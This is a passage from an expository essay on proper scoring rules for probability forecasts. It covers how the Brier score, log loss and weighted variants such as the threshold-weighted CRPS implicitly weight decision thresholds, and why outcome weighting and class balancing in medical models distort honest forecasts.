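Anyone who grades forecasts with the Brier score or log loss takes a position on which errors matter, because both rules have a threshold weight. At threshold t, the weight is a constant 2 for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss. People may not realize they have taken this position, since they seldom draw up a table of costs before choosing a rule.

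The Brier score looks like the neutral choice because it counts every threshold equally. However, a threshold stands for a view about costs. If one miss is as bad as k false alarms, then t = 1/(1 + k), and equal steps in t are very unequal steps in k. This table sorts the thresholds below 0.5 by cost ratio and gives the total weight that each rule puts on each range:

| One miss is as bad as | Thresholds | Brier weight | Log-loss weight |
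|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 false alarms | 0.091 to 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.0099 to 0.091 | 0.16 | 2.30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.0010 to 0.0099 | 0.018 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 2.30 |

Log loss has the same weight in every row, and would in any further rows, so its total weight is infinite. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, describe it as averaging uniformly over log-odds, the logarithm of t/(1 − t). The Brier score therefore spreads its weight evenly over probabilities, while log loss spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. A designer who doesn't know what costs her users face, and wants to treat them all alike, still has to choose between these scales.

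*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) checked the log-loss weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), in simulations of systems that combine two probability reports into one. For one way of combining them, the excess log loss was 0.0891 bits per forecast (using base-2 logarithms). Adding up the extra losses from decisions at every threshold t, with that weight, gave the same figure.

### A percentage point near zero and a percentage point in the middle

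Suppose one forecaster believes 0.01 and reports 0.0001, while another believes 0.50 and reports 0.51. Both are off by about one percentage point.

| Belief | Report | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0362 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by (p − q)², which depends only on the distance between p and q. Under log loss, the excess also depends on where the two probabilities lie. Forecasting 0.01% for an event with a 1% chance and forecasting 49.01% for an event with a 50% chance are both errors of 0.99 percentage points, but the first adds about 180 times as much expected log loss as the second.

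Most of this factor comes from the total weight on the thresholds between belief and report. Log loss puts a weight of 4.6 on the thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.01 and only 0.04 on those from 0.50 to 0.51, a ratio of about 115. The rest comes from where the weight lies within each range. Between 0.0001 and 0.01 it is concentrated near the report, far from the belief, where the forecaster herself expects decisions to lose the most.

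Whether 180 is a sensible number depends on the event. If the forecast is about a dam failure, somebody who hears 0.0001 instead of 0.01 may skip an inspection that was worth paying for, whereas few people would act differently on 0.51 than on 0.50. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends log loss to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives the forecaster a reason to think carefully before she states one. The Brier score gives her very little reason, since reporting 0 when she believes the dam has a 0.001 chance of failing adds only one millionth of a point to her expected loss.

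### A house fire and a rainy day

Levinstein asks which weight would fit his own decisions, starting with whether his house will burn down in the next year. He says that believing this has a probability of 0.01 is very different from believing it has a probability of 0.0001, because at 0.01 he would probably pay quite a bit for insurance. His losses near zero therefore behave much like log loss.

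Suppose the house is worth $500,000 and a policy covers all of it. An owner who minimises expected loss buys the policy if the premium is less than her probability of a fire times $500,000. Her threshold is the premium divided by the value of the house, and the stakes are $500,000 whatever the premium. The Brier score fits an owner who thinks every premium from $0 to $500,000 is equally likely, so she expects half her quotes to be above $250,000. Log loss fits an owner who is about as likely to be quoted $50 to $500 as $500 to $5,000, which is much closer to real insurance.

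But log loss also makes a quote between 5 cents and 50 cents just as likely as one between $500 and $5,000. Its weight has no finite total, so it can't be a probability distribution over all premiums, but we can still compare two ranges. Nobody sells policies for 5 to 50 cents, and Levinstein says that one in a million and one in ten million are roughly equivalent for his practical purposes, because at either figure he is effectively certain that the house won't burn down. If it does burn down, log loss penalises a report of one in ten million by 2.3 more than a report of one in a million, which is the same as the difference between reporting 0.001 and 0.01. He concludes that log loss isn't a perfect fit. A better weight for the fire would follow log loss across the premiums that insurers charge, then shrink towards zero below them.

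Rain is different again. Levinstein's decisions about umbrellas, baseball tickets and picnics turn on whether rain is more or less likely than about 0.5, and he doubts that any of them depends on which side of 0.05 or 0.95 his belief lies. For rain he suggests the *spherical score*, another strictly proper rule. As a penalty it is 1 − q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event occurs, with q and 1 − q exchanged in the numerator if it doesn't. Its weight is highest in the middle. Here are the weights of all three rules, each relative to its own weight at 0.5:

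| Threshold | Spherical | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.000001 | 0.35 | 1 | 250,000 |

Levinstein calls the spherical score a good approximation for rain. But it still gives the threshold 0.05 about 40% as much weight as the threshold 0.5, even though he doubts that he will ever face a decision at 0.05.

### Why neither rule can say that misses are worse

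Suppose the flood agency stops forecasting floods and starts forecasting "no flood". A forecast of 0.1 becomes a forecast of 0.9 for the opposite event. If the river then floods, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.303 under either wording. In symbols,

S(q, 1) = S(1 − q, 0),

and the weight has the matching property w(t) = w(1 − t). For every bit of weight on a threshold where misses are worse, there is an equal bit on the mirror-image threshold where false alarms are worse by the same ratio.

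This doesn't suit the flood agency. Its threshold is 0.05, but both rules give as much weight to 0.95 as to 0.05, and 0.95 is the threshold of someone who considers one false alarm as bad as nineteen misses. If a forecaster believes 0.10 and reports 0.02, the agency leaves a town in place when it should have evacuated. If a forecaster believes 0.90 and reports 0.98, the agency evacuates either way. But the excess penalty is the same in both cases, at 0.0064 on the Brier score and 0.084 on log loss.

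Flores and colleagues are only partly right to suggest that log loss's sensitivity to tail risks may be desirable when one type of error, such as a miss, is disproportionately harmful.

Any extra weight that the Brier score or log loss gives to misses comes from the forecasts, not the rule. When floods are rare, nearly all forecasts are low, so the thresholds that distinguish forecasters are low too, and at low thresholds a miss matters more than a false alarm. For an event that usually happens, forecasts are high, and both scores depend mainly on thresholds where false alarms matter more.

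Log loss penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two reports are equally far from the true probability, log loss gives the less confident one a better expected score, while the Brier score gives both the same expected score. When the true probability is below 0.5, log loss therefore penalises reporting too low more than reporting too high by the same amount, as the flood agency wants. When the true probability is 0.7, log loss penalises a report of 0.9 more than a report of 0.5, which doesn't help the agency because it evacuates at both. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

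### Whether a forecast should ever cost infinitely much

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, rejected log loss partly because its penalty can be infinite. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he says that its users commit themselves to taking small differences between small probabilities very seriously. They also have to regard it as "an unforgivable sin" to call something extremely improbable impossible and be wrong. Selten found this value judgement unacceptable. (A later section takes up his own case for the Brier score.)

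Real forecasters do sometimes assign zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193, but its mean log loss was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. After one infinite penalty, no later forecast can bring the average back down. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists this among the undesirable properties of log loss for a system that trains people to forecast.

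The best reply comes from gambling. Tammet and colleagues describe a bettor who, in every round, divides all her wealth between an event and its opposite at even odds, putting the fraction q on the event. With $100 and q = 0.8, she stakes $80 and $20, and ends the round with $160 if the event occurs and $40 if it doesn't. The logarithm of her wealth grows by a constant minus her log loss, so the report that minimises her expected log loss also maximises her long-run rate of growth. This is a form of Kelly betting, based on Kelly's 1956 analysis. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the result for a bettor facing a bookmaker, where the logarithm of the factor by which her bank grows equals the difference between their log scores.

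A bettor of this kind who reports 0 stakes nothing on the event. If it occurs, she loses everything and can't win it back, so an infinite penalty describes her position accurately. The 180-fold comparison also makes sense for her. Suppose she bets on 100 events that she believes each have probability 0.01, and one occurs, as she expects. If she bets as though the probability were 0.0001, she ends up with about 1/37 of the wealth she would have had by betting on her true belief. If she instead bets on 100 coin tosses as though the probability of heads were 0.51, and half come up heads, she ends up with 98% of what she would have had by betting at 0.50.

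Log loss therefore suits someone who stakes everything she has in every round, but few users of forecasts do that. In Levinstein's example of a bet that matches the Brier score, the ticket never costs more than $2, so no single forecast can ruin the buyer. The reply also doesn't answer Selten's complaint about small differences. A forecaster can avoid the infinite penalty by never reporting exactly 0, but log loss will still score one in a million differently from one in ten million, even if the difference doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

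Capping the penalty, an obvious compromise, can make a score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which is about training language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, so no penalty can exceed 6.9. The paper shows by a counterexample that this score is not proper. For instance, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.002 expects a penalty of 0.0144 if she reports that and 0.0138 if she reports 0. Reporting 0 lowers her penalty if the event doesn't occur, and the cap limits her penalty if it does.

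Limiting the forecasts themselves avoids this. Before computing either penalty, Tammet and colleagues replace any forecast below one in a million with one in a million, and limit forecasts near 1 in the same way. All forecasts beyond the same limit then get the same score as each other, whichever outcome occurs, so the rule stays proper but not strictly proper. The weight on each threshold is the same as in log loss between the limits and zero outside them, which is roughly the weighting needed in Levinstein's house fire example. Choosing the limit still requires a judgement about which small probabilities matter.

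### When the user has only one threshold

The Brier score's equal weights have drawn criticism too, notably in medicine. Flores and colleagues report that Assel and others (2017) object to averaging over all thresholds because it gives weight to trade-offs between false positives and false negatives that no clinician would consider plausible. If the plausible thresholds for a lymph node biopsy run from 5% to 20%, 85% of the Brier score's weight lies outside them.

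Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, measures the decisions made at each threshold by their *Youden index*, the share of events acted on minus the share of non-events acted on. He proves that if a forecast always gives the true probability for each risk group, its Brier skill score, measured against always forecasting the base rate, is the average Youden index over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score therefore gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even if the decision maker uses only one of them.

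He uses an example with three risk groups whose true probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose the groups are equally large. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 treats the upper two groups, and her decision has a Youden index of 0.45. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9 lead to treating only the top group, with an index of 0.63. Treating everyone or no one has an index of zero. The skill score is

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.63 ≈ 0.47,

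where 0.2 and 0.6 are the widths of the two ranges of thresholds. About four-fifths of the doctor's figure comes from a decision that she never takes.

The Youden index leaves out how much misses and false alarms matter, so Baranovski's average differs from the average of decision losses in the previous section. The complaint still applies, because the Brier score also weights all thresholds equally in the average of decision losses. It applies to log loss too, which gives a threshold of 5% only about twice the weight of one of 90%. The complaint is weaker for a weather service that publishes one forecast for thousands of people with unknown thresholds, because the service needs a score that gives some weight to all of those thresholds, though not necessarily equal weight.

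A user like the flood agency, which minds misses more than false alarms, needs a rule with an asymmetric w. Adjusting the two standard rules won't produce one. A question weight leaves the balance between thresholds unchanged. Adding the two rules together, in any proportion, gives a w between flat and steep, but it is still symmetric because both rules' weights are.

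## Why weighting the penalty by the outcome changes the honest forecast

The Brier score and log loss penalize misses and false alarms equally. Multiplying the penalty when the event occurs makes misses count for more, but it also gives forecasters a reason to report a probability they don't believe. Suppose a clinic thinks one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless referrals, which gives it a decision threshold of 0.1. It therefore multiplies the Brier penalty by 9 for each patient who turns out to have cancer. This multiplier is an outcome weight, because nobody knows whether it applies until the diagnosis is made. A forecaster who believes a patient has a 10% chance of cancer now minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 50%.

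### The distortion formula

Let a be the weight when the event occurs, and leave the penalty alone when it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p who reports q then expects a penalty of

ap · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The two multipliers, ap and 1 − p, no longer add up to 1. Dividing the whole expression by their sum turns them back into probabilities, and it doesn't affect which report is best, because the sum contains no q. The result is

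r · S(q, 1) + (1 − r) · S(q, 0), where r = ap/(ap + 1 − p).

This is what a forecaster with belief r would expect under the original, unweighted rule. If that rule is strictly proper, the single best report is q = r. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for S, so the distortion is the same for the Brier score, log loss and every other strictly proper rule.

With a = 9, these are the reports that minimise the expected penalty:

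| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 0.321 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.794 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 |

The incentive to misreport is large. Under the weighted Brier score, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.10 expects a penalty of 0.738 if she reports 0.10 and 0.45 if she reports 0.50.

The change is easier to describe in odds, the ratio of p to 1 − p. The weight multiplies the odds by a, so when a is 9, a belief of 1 to 9 becomes a report of 9 to 9. On the log-odds scale, it adds ln a to every belief. The effect is the same as if every patient with cancer came through the clinic nine times. Among patients like this one, half of the visits would then be by people with cancer, so 50% would be the right forecast.

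Forecasters would report honestly if the weight were kept secret until the end of the year, but the comparison between them would be unfair. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and one forecaster gives every patient a probability of 0.1 while another gives every patient 0.4. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.18. If errors on patients with cancer count nine times as much, the second has the better score, 0.468 against 0.738.

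Adding a fixed amount to the penalty for every patient who has cancer would keep the scoring rule proper, but it would not change any comparison between forecasters, just as with the floods in the first section.

### Counting the costs twice

Anyone who knows a can undo the distortion. Solving the formula for p gives

p = r/(r + a(1 − r)),

which turns a report of 0.5 back into 0.1 when a = 9. The weighted score therefore destroys no information, as long as whoever reads the report knows that it needs converting.

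Suppose the clinic doesn't know the forecast is inflated and applies its usual threshold of 0.1, which it chose because it considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless referral. A forecaster who reports 0.1 actually believes the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.2%. The clinic therefore refers every patient above 1.2%, as though one missed cancer were as bad as 81 needless referrals. The ratio is 9 squared because the clinic's preference is counted in both the score and the threshold.

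Take a patient with a 5% chance of cancer. By the clinic's own losses, sending her home has an expected loss of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 and referring her has an expected loss of 0.95, so it should send her home. But the forecaster reports 0.321, so the clinic refers her.

If a clinic makes only this one decision, it can compare the inflated forecast with 0.5, the correct threshold for it, and act just as it would with an honest forecast and a threshold of 0.1. So outcome weighting can work for producing a yes-or-no answer. It goes wrong when someone treats the inflated forecast as a probability, for instance by telling the patient that she has a 50% chance of cancer, or by passing the forecast on to a surgeon who weighs the errors differently.

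Engineers who work on speaker recognition have a tidy way around this. Their programs estimate whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, and the answer depends partly on how likely that was before anyone listened. In Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, the training penalty gives recordings of the target speaker a total weight of π and all other recordings a total weight of 1 − π. They treat π as an artificial prior probability. The program itself outputs only the strength of the evidence, as an amount to add to the log odds. Before scoring, the procedure adds the log odds of π to that output, so the score receives the shifted probability that the weights call for, while the output stays free of the shift. A user then adds the log odds that suit her own case. (The asymmetric version of log loss in the next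 section rests on a similar repair.)

Their experiments also show that the weight can still affect the output after the shift is removed. They calibrated a recogniser by scaling its raw scores and adding a constant, which leaves only two numbers to choose. No choice of these numbers made the output accurate over the whole range, so π and the scoring rule together determined where it was accurate. With enough data and a procedure that could fit any pattern, π would have made no difference to the output.

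### Balanced training data in medicine

In medical prediction, the same distortion usually comes from changing the data. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time. Many researchers see this imbalance between sick and healthy patients as a problem, so they make the two groups equal in size before fitting the model. Random oversampling duplicates the records of sick patients, and random undersampling discards those of healthy ones. SMOTE creates artificial records of sick patients, with measurements that lie between those of real ones.

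Including each sick patient nine times in the training data gives the same total penalty as including that patient once with a weight of 9. Random oversampling has the same effect on average, and so does random undersampling, except that it discards data. If a fraction f of the original patients are sick, balancing the groups is like weighting sick patients by (1 − f)/f. By the distortion formula, a model trained on the balanced data with a proper score should then overstate the log odds of disease by ln((1 − f)/f).

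In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) ran the first careful test, using logistic regression, which minimises log loss. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and event fractions of 1%, 10% or 30%. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. They also fitted models to real data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, a fifth of whom had cancer.

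Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount you have to add to a model's log odds to make its predictions right on average. The median intercept in the simulations lay between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing, but was strongly negative with balancing, which means the balanced models predicted risks that were too high. The table compares the size of this overstatement with the formula. It also includes a heart-disease model from a later study, *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026).

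| Data | Event fraction | Overstatement predicted by the formula | Overstatement measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1% | 4.60 | 4.5 or more |
| Simulation | 10% | 2.20 | 2.1 or more |
| Simulation | 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| Ovarian cancer | 19% | 1.44 | 1.32 to 1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11% | 2.08 | 2.05 to 2.12 |

The fit is close even for SMOTE, whose synthetic patients aren't exact copies of real ones. Overstating the log odds by 4.6 turns a true risk of 1% into a predicted risk of 50%.

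Researchers accept this because they expect balancing to help a model tell sick patients from healthy ones. The usual measure of that ability is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the simulations, balancing never raised the median area above the uncorrected model's. In the ovarian data, the area was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method.

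Balancing did change which women the models flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models caught about 30% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours, while the balanced models caught between 69% and 75% and cleared between 74% and 78%. But lowering the uncorrected models' threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, brought their results into the same range. As the formula implies, a balanced model at 0.5 and an uncorrected model at a lower threshold make much the same decisions.

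The ovarian data also show double counting. The *net benefit* of a model at a threshold t is the share of patients it correctly flags, minus t/(1 − t) times the share it flags needlessly. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. The balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so a hospital using those thresholds would have done better to refer no one. By the inverse formula, a forecast of 0.3 from these models corresponded to a risk of about 0.09.

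Methods more flexible than logistic regression might behave differently. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They combined six algorithms with four ways of balancing and with no balancing, and trained each of the 30 resulting models on 2,000 datasets in each of 18 scenarios. When events were rarer than non-events, balancing again led to overstated risks. The main exception was random forests trained on oversampled data, which often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. In a test on real intensive-care patients, however, every corrected model overstated the risk of death, including the random forests.

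With an event fraction of 2%, balancing raised the median Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. The increase shows how far balancing moved the predicted risks. A forecast of zero for everyone would also have scored 0.02, so the uncorrected model's score doesn't show that it predicted well.

*Tipping the Balance* covers ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. For some of them, Andersen and colleagues invited the researchers who had published the original models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. Balancing typically lowered the area under the curve by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In one dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling improved the area under the curve from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. The model of cardiovascular death was an exception,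 because it overstated the log odds by 3.3 even on the original data, about as much as balancing would have caused, and SMOTE slightly improved its Brier score.

These studies balanced the groups completely, and milder corrections would distort the forecasts less. They also resampled patients instead of weighting the penalty, so the main evidence about class weights is the algebra. That seems enough for logistic regression, because including a patient's record twice adds the same amount to the total penalty as doubling that patient's weight.

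How well a model trained on balanced data can be corrected afterwards depends on the algorithm. In the 2022 simulations, shifting the intercept brought its median back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except when undersampling with 24 predictors and about 25 events left some 50 patients in all and standard regression failed to converge. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, propose a formula for correcting the predictions of models trained on balanced data. The corrected predictions were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. For more flexible algorithms, Carriero and colleagues found that a shift removed the average overstatement but often left other errors, because balancing had also made some predictions too extreme. In a few cases, all involving random forests or support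 vector machines, the shifted model performed slightly better than one trained without balancing.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

One argument for balancing relies on a score that balancing improves automatically. In 2014, Wallace and Dahabreh reported that undersampling improved probability estimates for the rarer group, based on a Brier score calculated from that group alone. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that a lower score there only means the model gave sick patients probabilities closer to 1. A model that gave everyone a probability of 1 would score zero, the best possible score.

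Similarly, after a disaster such as a river flood, journalists look up who predicted it but ignore the forecasts for days when the river didn't flood. This is the most extreme form of outcome weighting, with a positive weight for floods and zero for everything else. The expected penalty is then p · S(q, 1), and a forecaster who thinks a flood is at all possible minimises it by reporting 1.

Suppose floods happen on 10 days out of 100. An honest forecaster with no further information says 0.1 every day, and an alarmist says 0.9 every day. On the flood days alone, the alarmist's average Brier penalty is 0.01 and the honest forecaster's is 0.81. Over all 100 days, the alarmist averages 0.73 and the honest forecaster 0.09. A forecaster who expects to be questioned only after disasters therefore has to choose between forecasting honestly and protecting her reputation. This is commonly called the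 *forecaster's dilemma*. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) cite a 2017 discussion of it by Lerch and others.

An agency can grade only the dangerous days and still reward honest forecasts, as long as it chooses those days before the outcome is known. For example, it can grade only the days on which the river was already above three metres that morning, which gives those days a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. It can't grade only the days on which the river later rose above five metres, because that choice depends on the outcome being forecast.

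The same problem arises when the forecast is a probability distribution over a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest wind speed. Let g(y) be the forecaster's true belief, expressed as a probability density over the possible speeds y. If the grader multiplies the penalty by a weight v(y) that depends on the observed speed, the forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting a density proportional to v(y)g(y). The proof is the one given above for two outcomes. If v is 1 for gales and 0 for anything less, she does best by forecasting a gale with certainty.

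### Weighting the questions inside the forecast

A forecast distribution for wind speed answers many yes-or-no questions at once. For every level z, it gives a probability F(z) that the wind will be no stronger than z. One can grade each of these answers with the Brier score and add up the results, which gives the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

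The symbol 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed speed y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. Meteorologists use this score more than any other for forecasts of this kind.

The score has room for a preference about extremes, because each level z is a question with its own place in the sum. In 2011 Gneiting and Ranjan introduced the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which multiplies the squared term by a weight v(z):

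∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² v(z) dz.

The "threshold" in its name is a level of the quantity, such as 12 metres per second, not a decision threshold t, which is a probability. The weight v depends on the level z, not on the observed speed y, so it is a question weight and the score is proper. To concentrate on strong winds, the grader sets v to 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. Calm days still count, because the score on those days still depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the wind exceeding each level above the cutoff.

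An example shows how much the calm days matter. Suppose the wind speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16 metres per second, and the cutoff is 12. An honest forecaster reports that distribution, and an alarmist reports that the wind will certainly be between 12 and 16. These are their average penalties on the threshold-weighted CRPS:

| | Days at or below 12 | Days above 12 | All days |
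|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.083 | 1.417 | 0.417 |
| Alarmist | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.167 |

Over all days the alarmist loses, because three days in four are calm and he gets a large penalty on each. He would win, even on this score, if the grader counted only the windy days.

Log loss has a counterpart, the *censored likelihood score*, which Diks and others proposed in the same year. For a quantity, log loss is −ln f(y), where f is the density the forecaster reported. The censored version keeps that penalty above the cutoff. For any outcome at or below the cutoff, the penalty is −ln F(c), where c is the cutoff and F(c) is the total probability the forecaster gave to that whole region. All ordinary outcomes thus become a single outcome, "nothing extreme happened", and the score is log loss for a forecast that is detailed above c and coarse below it. With a weight v(y) that changes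 gradually, the formula is

−v(y) ln f(y) − (1 − v(y)) ln(1 − ∫ v(z)f(z) dz).

The first term alone is log loss with an outcome weight, and it is improper. The second term makes the whole score proper by penalizing the forecaster on ordinary days for the probability she assigned to extremes. In the wind example, when the observed speed is 14, the honest forecaster's penalty is 2.77 and the alarmist's is only 1.39. On a calm day, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.29 and the alarmist's is infinite, because he gave calm weather zero probability.

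Both scores ignore how the forecast spreads its probability below the cutoff. A forecaster who thinks there is a 75% chance of wind speeds of at most 12 metres per second could put all of that 75% on no wind at all and get the same score. Misreporting the lower speeds neither improves nor worsens her score, so the scores are proper but not strictly proper. This is a bigger problem when training a model to minimize its penalty, because many different models may reach the same minimum, and some of them may give absurd forecasts for ordinary weather.

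Wessel and colleagues solve this by adding the ordinary CRPS to γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS, where the positive number γ sets how much emphasis the extremes get. The sum is a threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 below the cutoff and 1 + γ above it. It is strictly proper wherever the CRPS is, so the forecaster has a reason to be accurate at all wind speeds and a stronger reason to be accurate about strong winds.

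### Training models to forecast strong winds

If a model can represent the true distribution and has unlimited data, this extra emphasis changes nothing, because every strictly proper score has its minimum at the true distribution. In practice, models are too simple and data are limited, so which errors remain depends on the score.

Wessel and colleagues illustrate this with two deliberately flawed forecasts of a simulated quantity. The first was calibrated overall but not for extremes, and the second was exactly right above the centre of the distribution but wrong below it. Their program could only choose how much weight to give each forecast in a mixture. Minimising log loss gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72, and the resulting mixture was calibrated neither overall nor for extremes. As they added more of the censored likelihood score, the weight on the first forecast moved towards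 zero.

Their main test used forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to March 2022. The cutoff was 12.5 metres per second, and about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded it. A forecaster is *tail calibrated* at the cutoff if winds above it occur as often as she predicts on average, and if the strengths of those winds are distributed as she predicts.

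They trained three kinds of model on the plain CRPS: a formula that adjusts the output of a conventional weather model, a neural network that makes the same kind of adjustment more flexibly, and a generative network that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. None was reliably calibrated for strong winds. They trained each network 100 times from different random starting points, and its 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS but very different tails, so the score was little help in separating the good versions from the bad.

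They then retrained the models with an extra term in the penalty, either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct measure of tail miscalibration, which is not a proper score. The table gives the changes relative to plain CRPS training, with γ = 5. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Extra term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
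| Simple formula | Direct measure | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Direct measure | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |
| Generative network | Direct measure | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |

The weighted score seems to be the better choice, because it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration from every model and barely worsened CRPS. The 187% figure is high because the simple formula had little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere.

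A further variant shows the forecaster's dilemma arising during training. The extra term scored only the predicted strength of a strong wind, given that one had occurred, and did not depend on how often the model predicted strong winds. Adding it made these conditional strengths more accurate but made performance on all the other measures much worse.

### How little a score can say about the far tail

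The weighted CRPS term halved the tail miscalibration, but the models' scores on the weighted CRPS itself improved by less than half a percent, even though that score was built for strong winds. Part of the reason applies to every proper score.

Suppose the highest level a river can reach next year has a true distribution G that stops at 8 metres, and let H be another distribution with no upper limit. A forecaster reports a mixture, with a weight of 0.999 on G and 0.001 on H. Her forecast wrongly has no upper limit, yet its excess expected CRPS is only 0.001², or one millionth, of the excess from reporting H outright. This is because mixing makes the gap between forecast and truth 1,000 times smaller at every level, and the score squares the gap. With a smaller weight on H, her forecast would still have no upper limit, and the excess would be even smaller.

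Other proper rules have the same weakness. Write ε for the share of H in the mixture, and imagine somebody who believes the mixture. Propriety means that she can't expect to gain by reporting G instead. With probability ε the outcome comes from H, and there reporting the mixture instead of G saves her at most D, the excess expected penalty of somebody who believes H and reports G. With probability 1 − ε it comes from G, and there it costs her exactly the excess we want to know. Since the switch from G to the mixture can't hurt her on balance,

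(1 − ε) × excess ≤ ε × D.

If D is finite, the excess can be made arbitrarily small. Under log loss, D can be infinite, as it would be here, but the excess is at most −ln(1 − ε), which also approaches zero as ε does.

The honest forecast still has the lowest expected penalty under a strictly proper rule, but forecasts with entirely wrong tails can have expected penalties arbitrarily close to it. A good score, even averaged over a long record, therefore can't establish whether flood size has an upper limit or how quickly larger floods become less likely. Threshold-weighted scores have the same limitation because they are proper too, and although a heavier weight increases D, a smaller ε offsets the increase.

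A score can still test the probability of passing a particular level if the record includes some cases. The flood agency can check its forecasters' probabilities for 6 metres, and perhaps for 7. In the wind study, Wessel and colleagues wanted a cutoff higher than 12.5 metres per second, because winds above that speed don't necessarily do any damage, but they had too few observations of stronger winds to use one.

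## Proper scoring rules with unequal costs

A scoring rule can penalize misses more heavily than false alarms and still reward honest forecasts, as long as most of its threshold weight w(t) lies below 0.5. A person who acts at a threshold in that range considers a miss worse than a false alarm. A threshold weight changes both penalties together, whereas an outcome weight multiplies only one.

### A rule that penalizes the worst miss three times as much as the worst false alarm

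Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed a family of weights with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

w(t) = tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹

They call it the *beta family*, after the beta distribution in statistics, which has the same shape. Raising β relative to α moves weight towards low thresholds. With α = 1 and β = 3, for example, the weight is (1 − t)², which falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.25 at t = 0.5 and to 0 at t = 1. The threshold formula then gives the penalties:

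S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − t)³ dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)⁴/4

S(q, 0) = ∫ t(1 − t)² dt from 0 to q = q²/2 − 2q³/3 + q⁴/4

The largest penalty for an event that occurs is 1/4, for a report of 0. That is three times the largest penalty for an event that doesn't occur, which is 1/12, for a report of 1.

An outcome weight of 3 on the Brier score gives the same ratio. To compare the two, multiply both beta penalties by 12, which changes no preference among errors:

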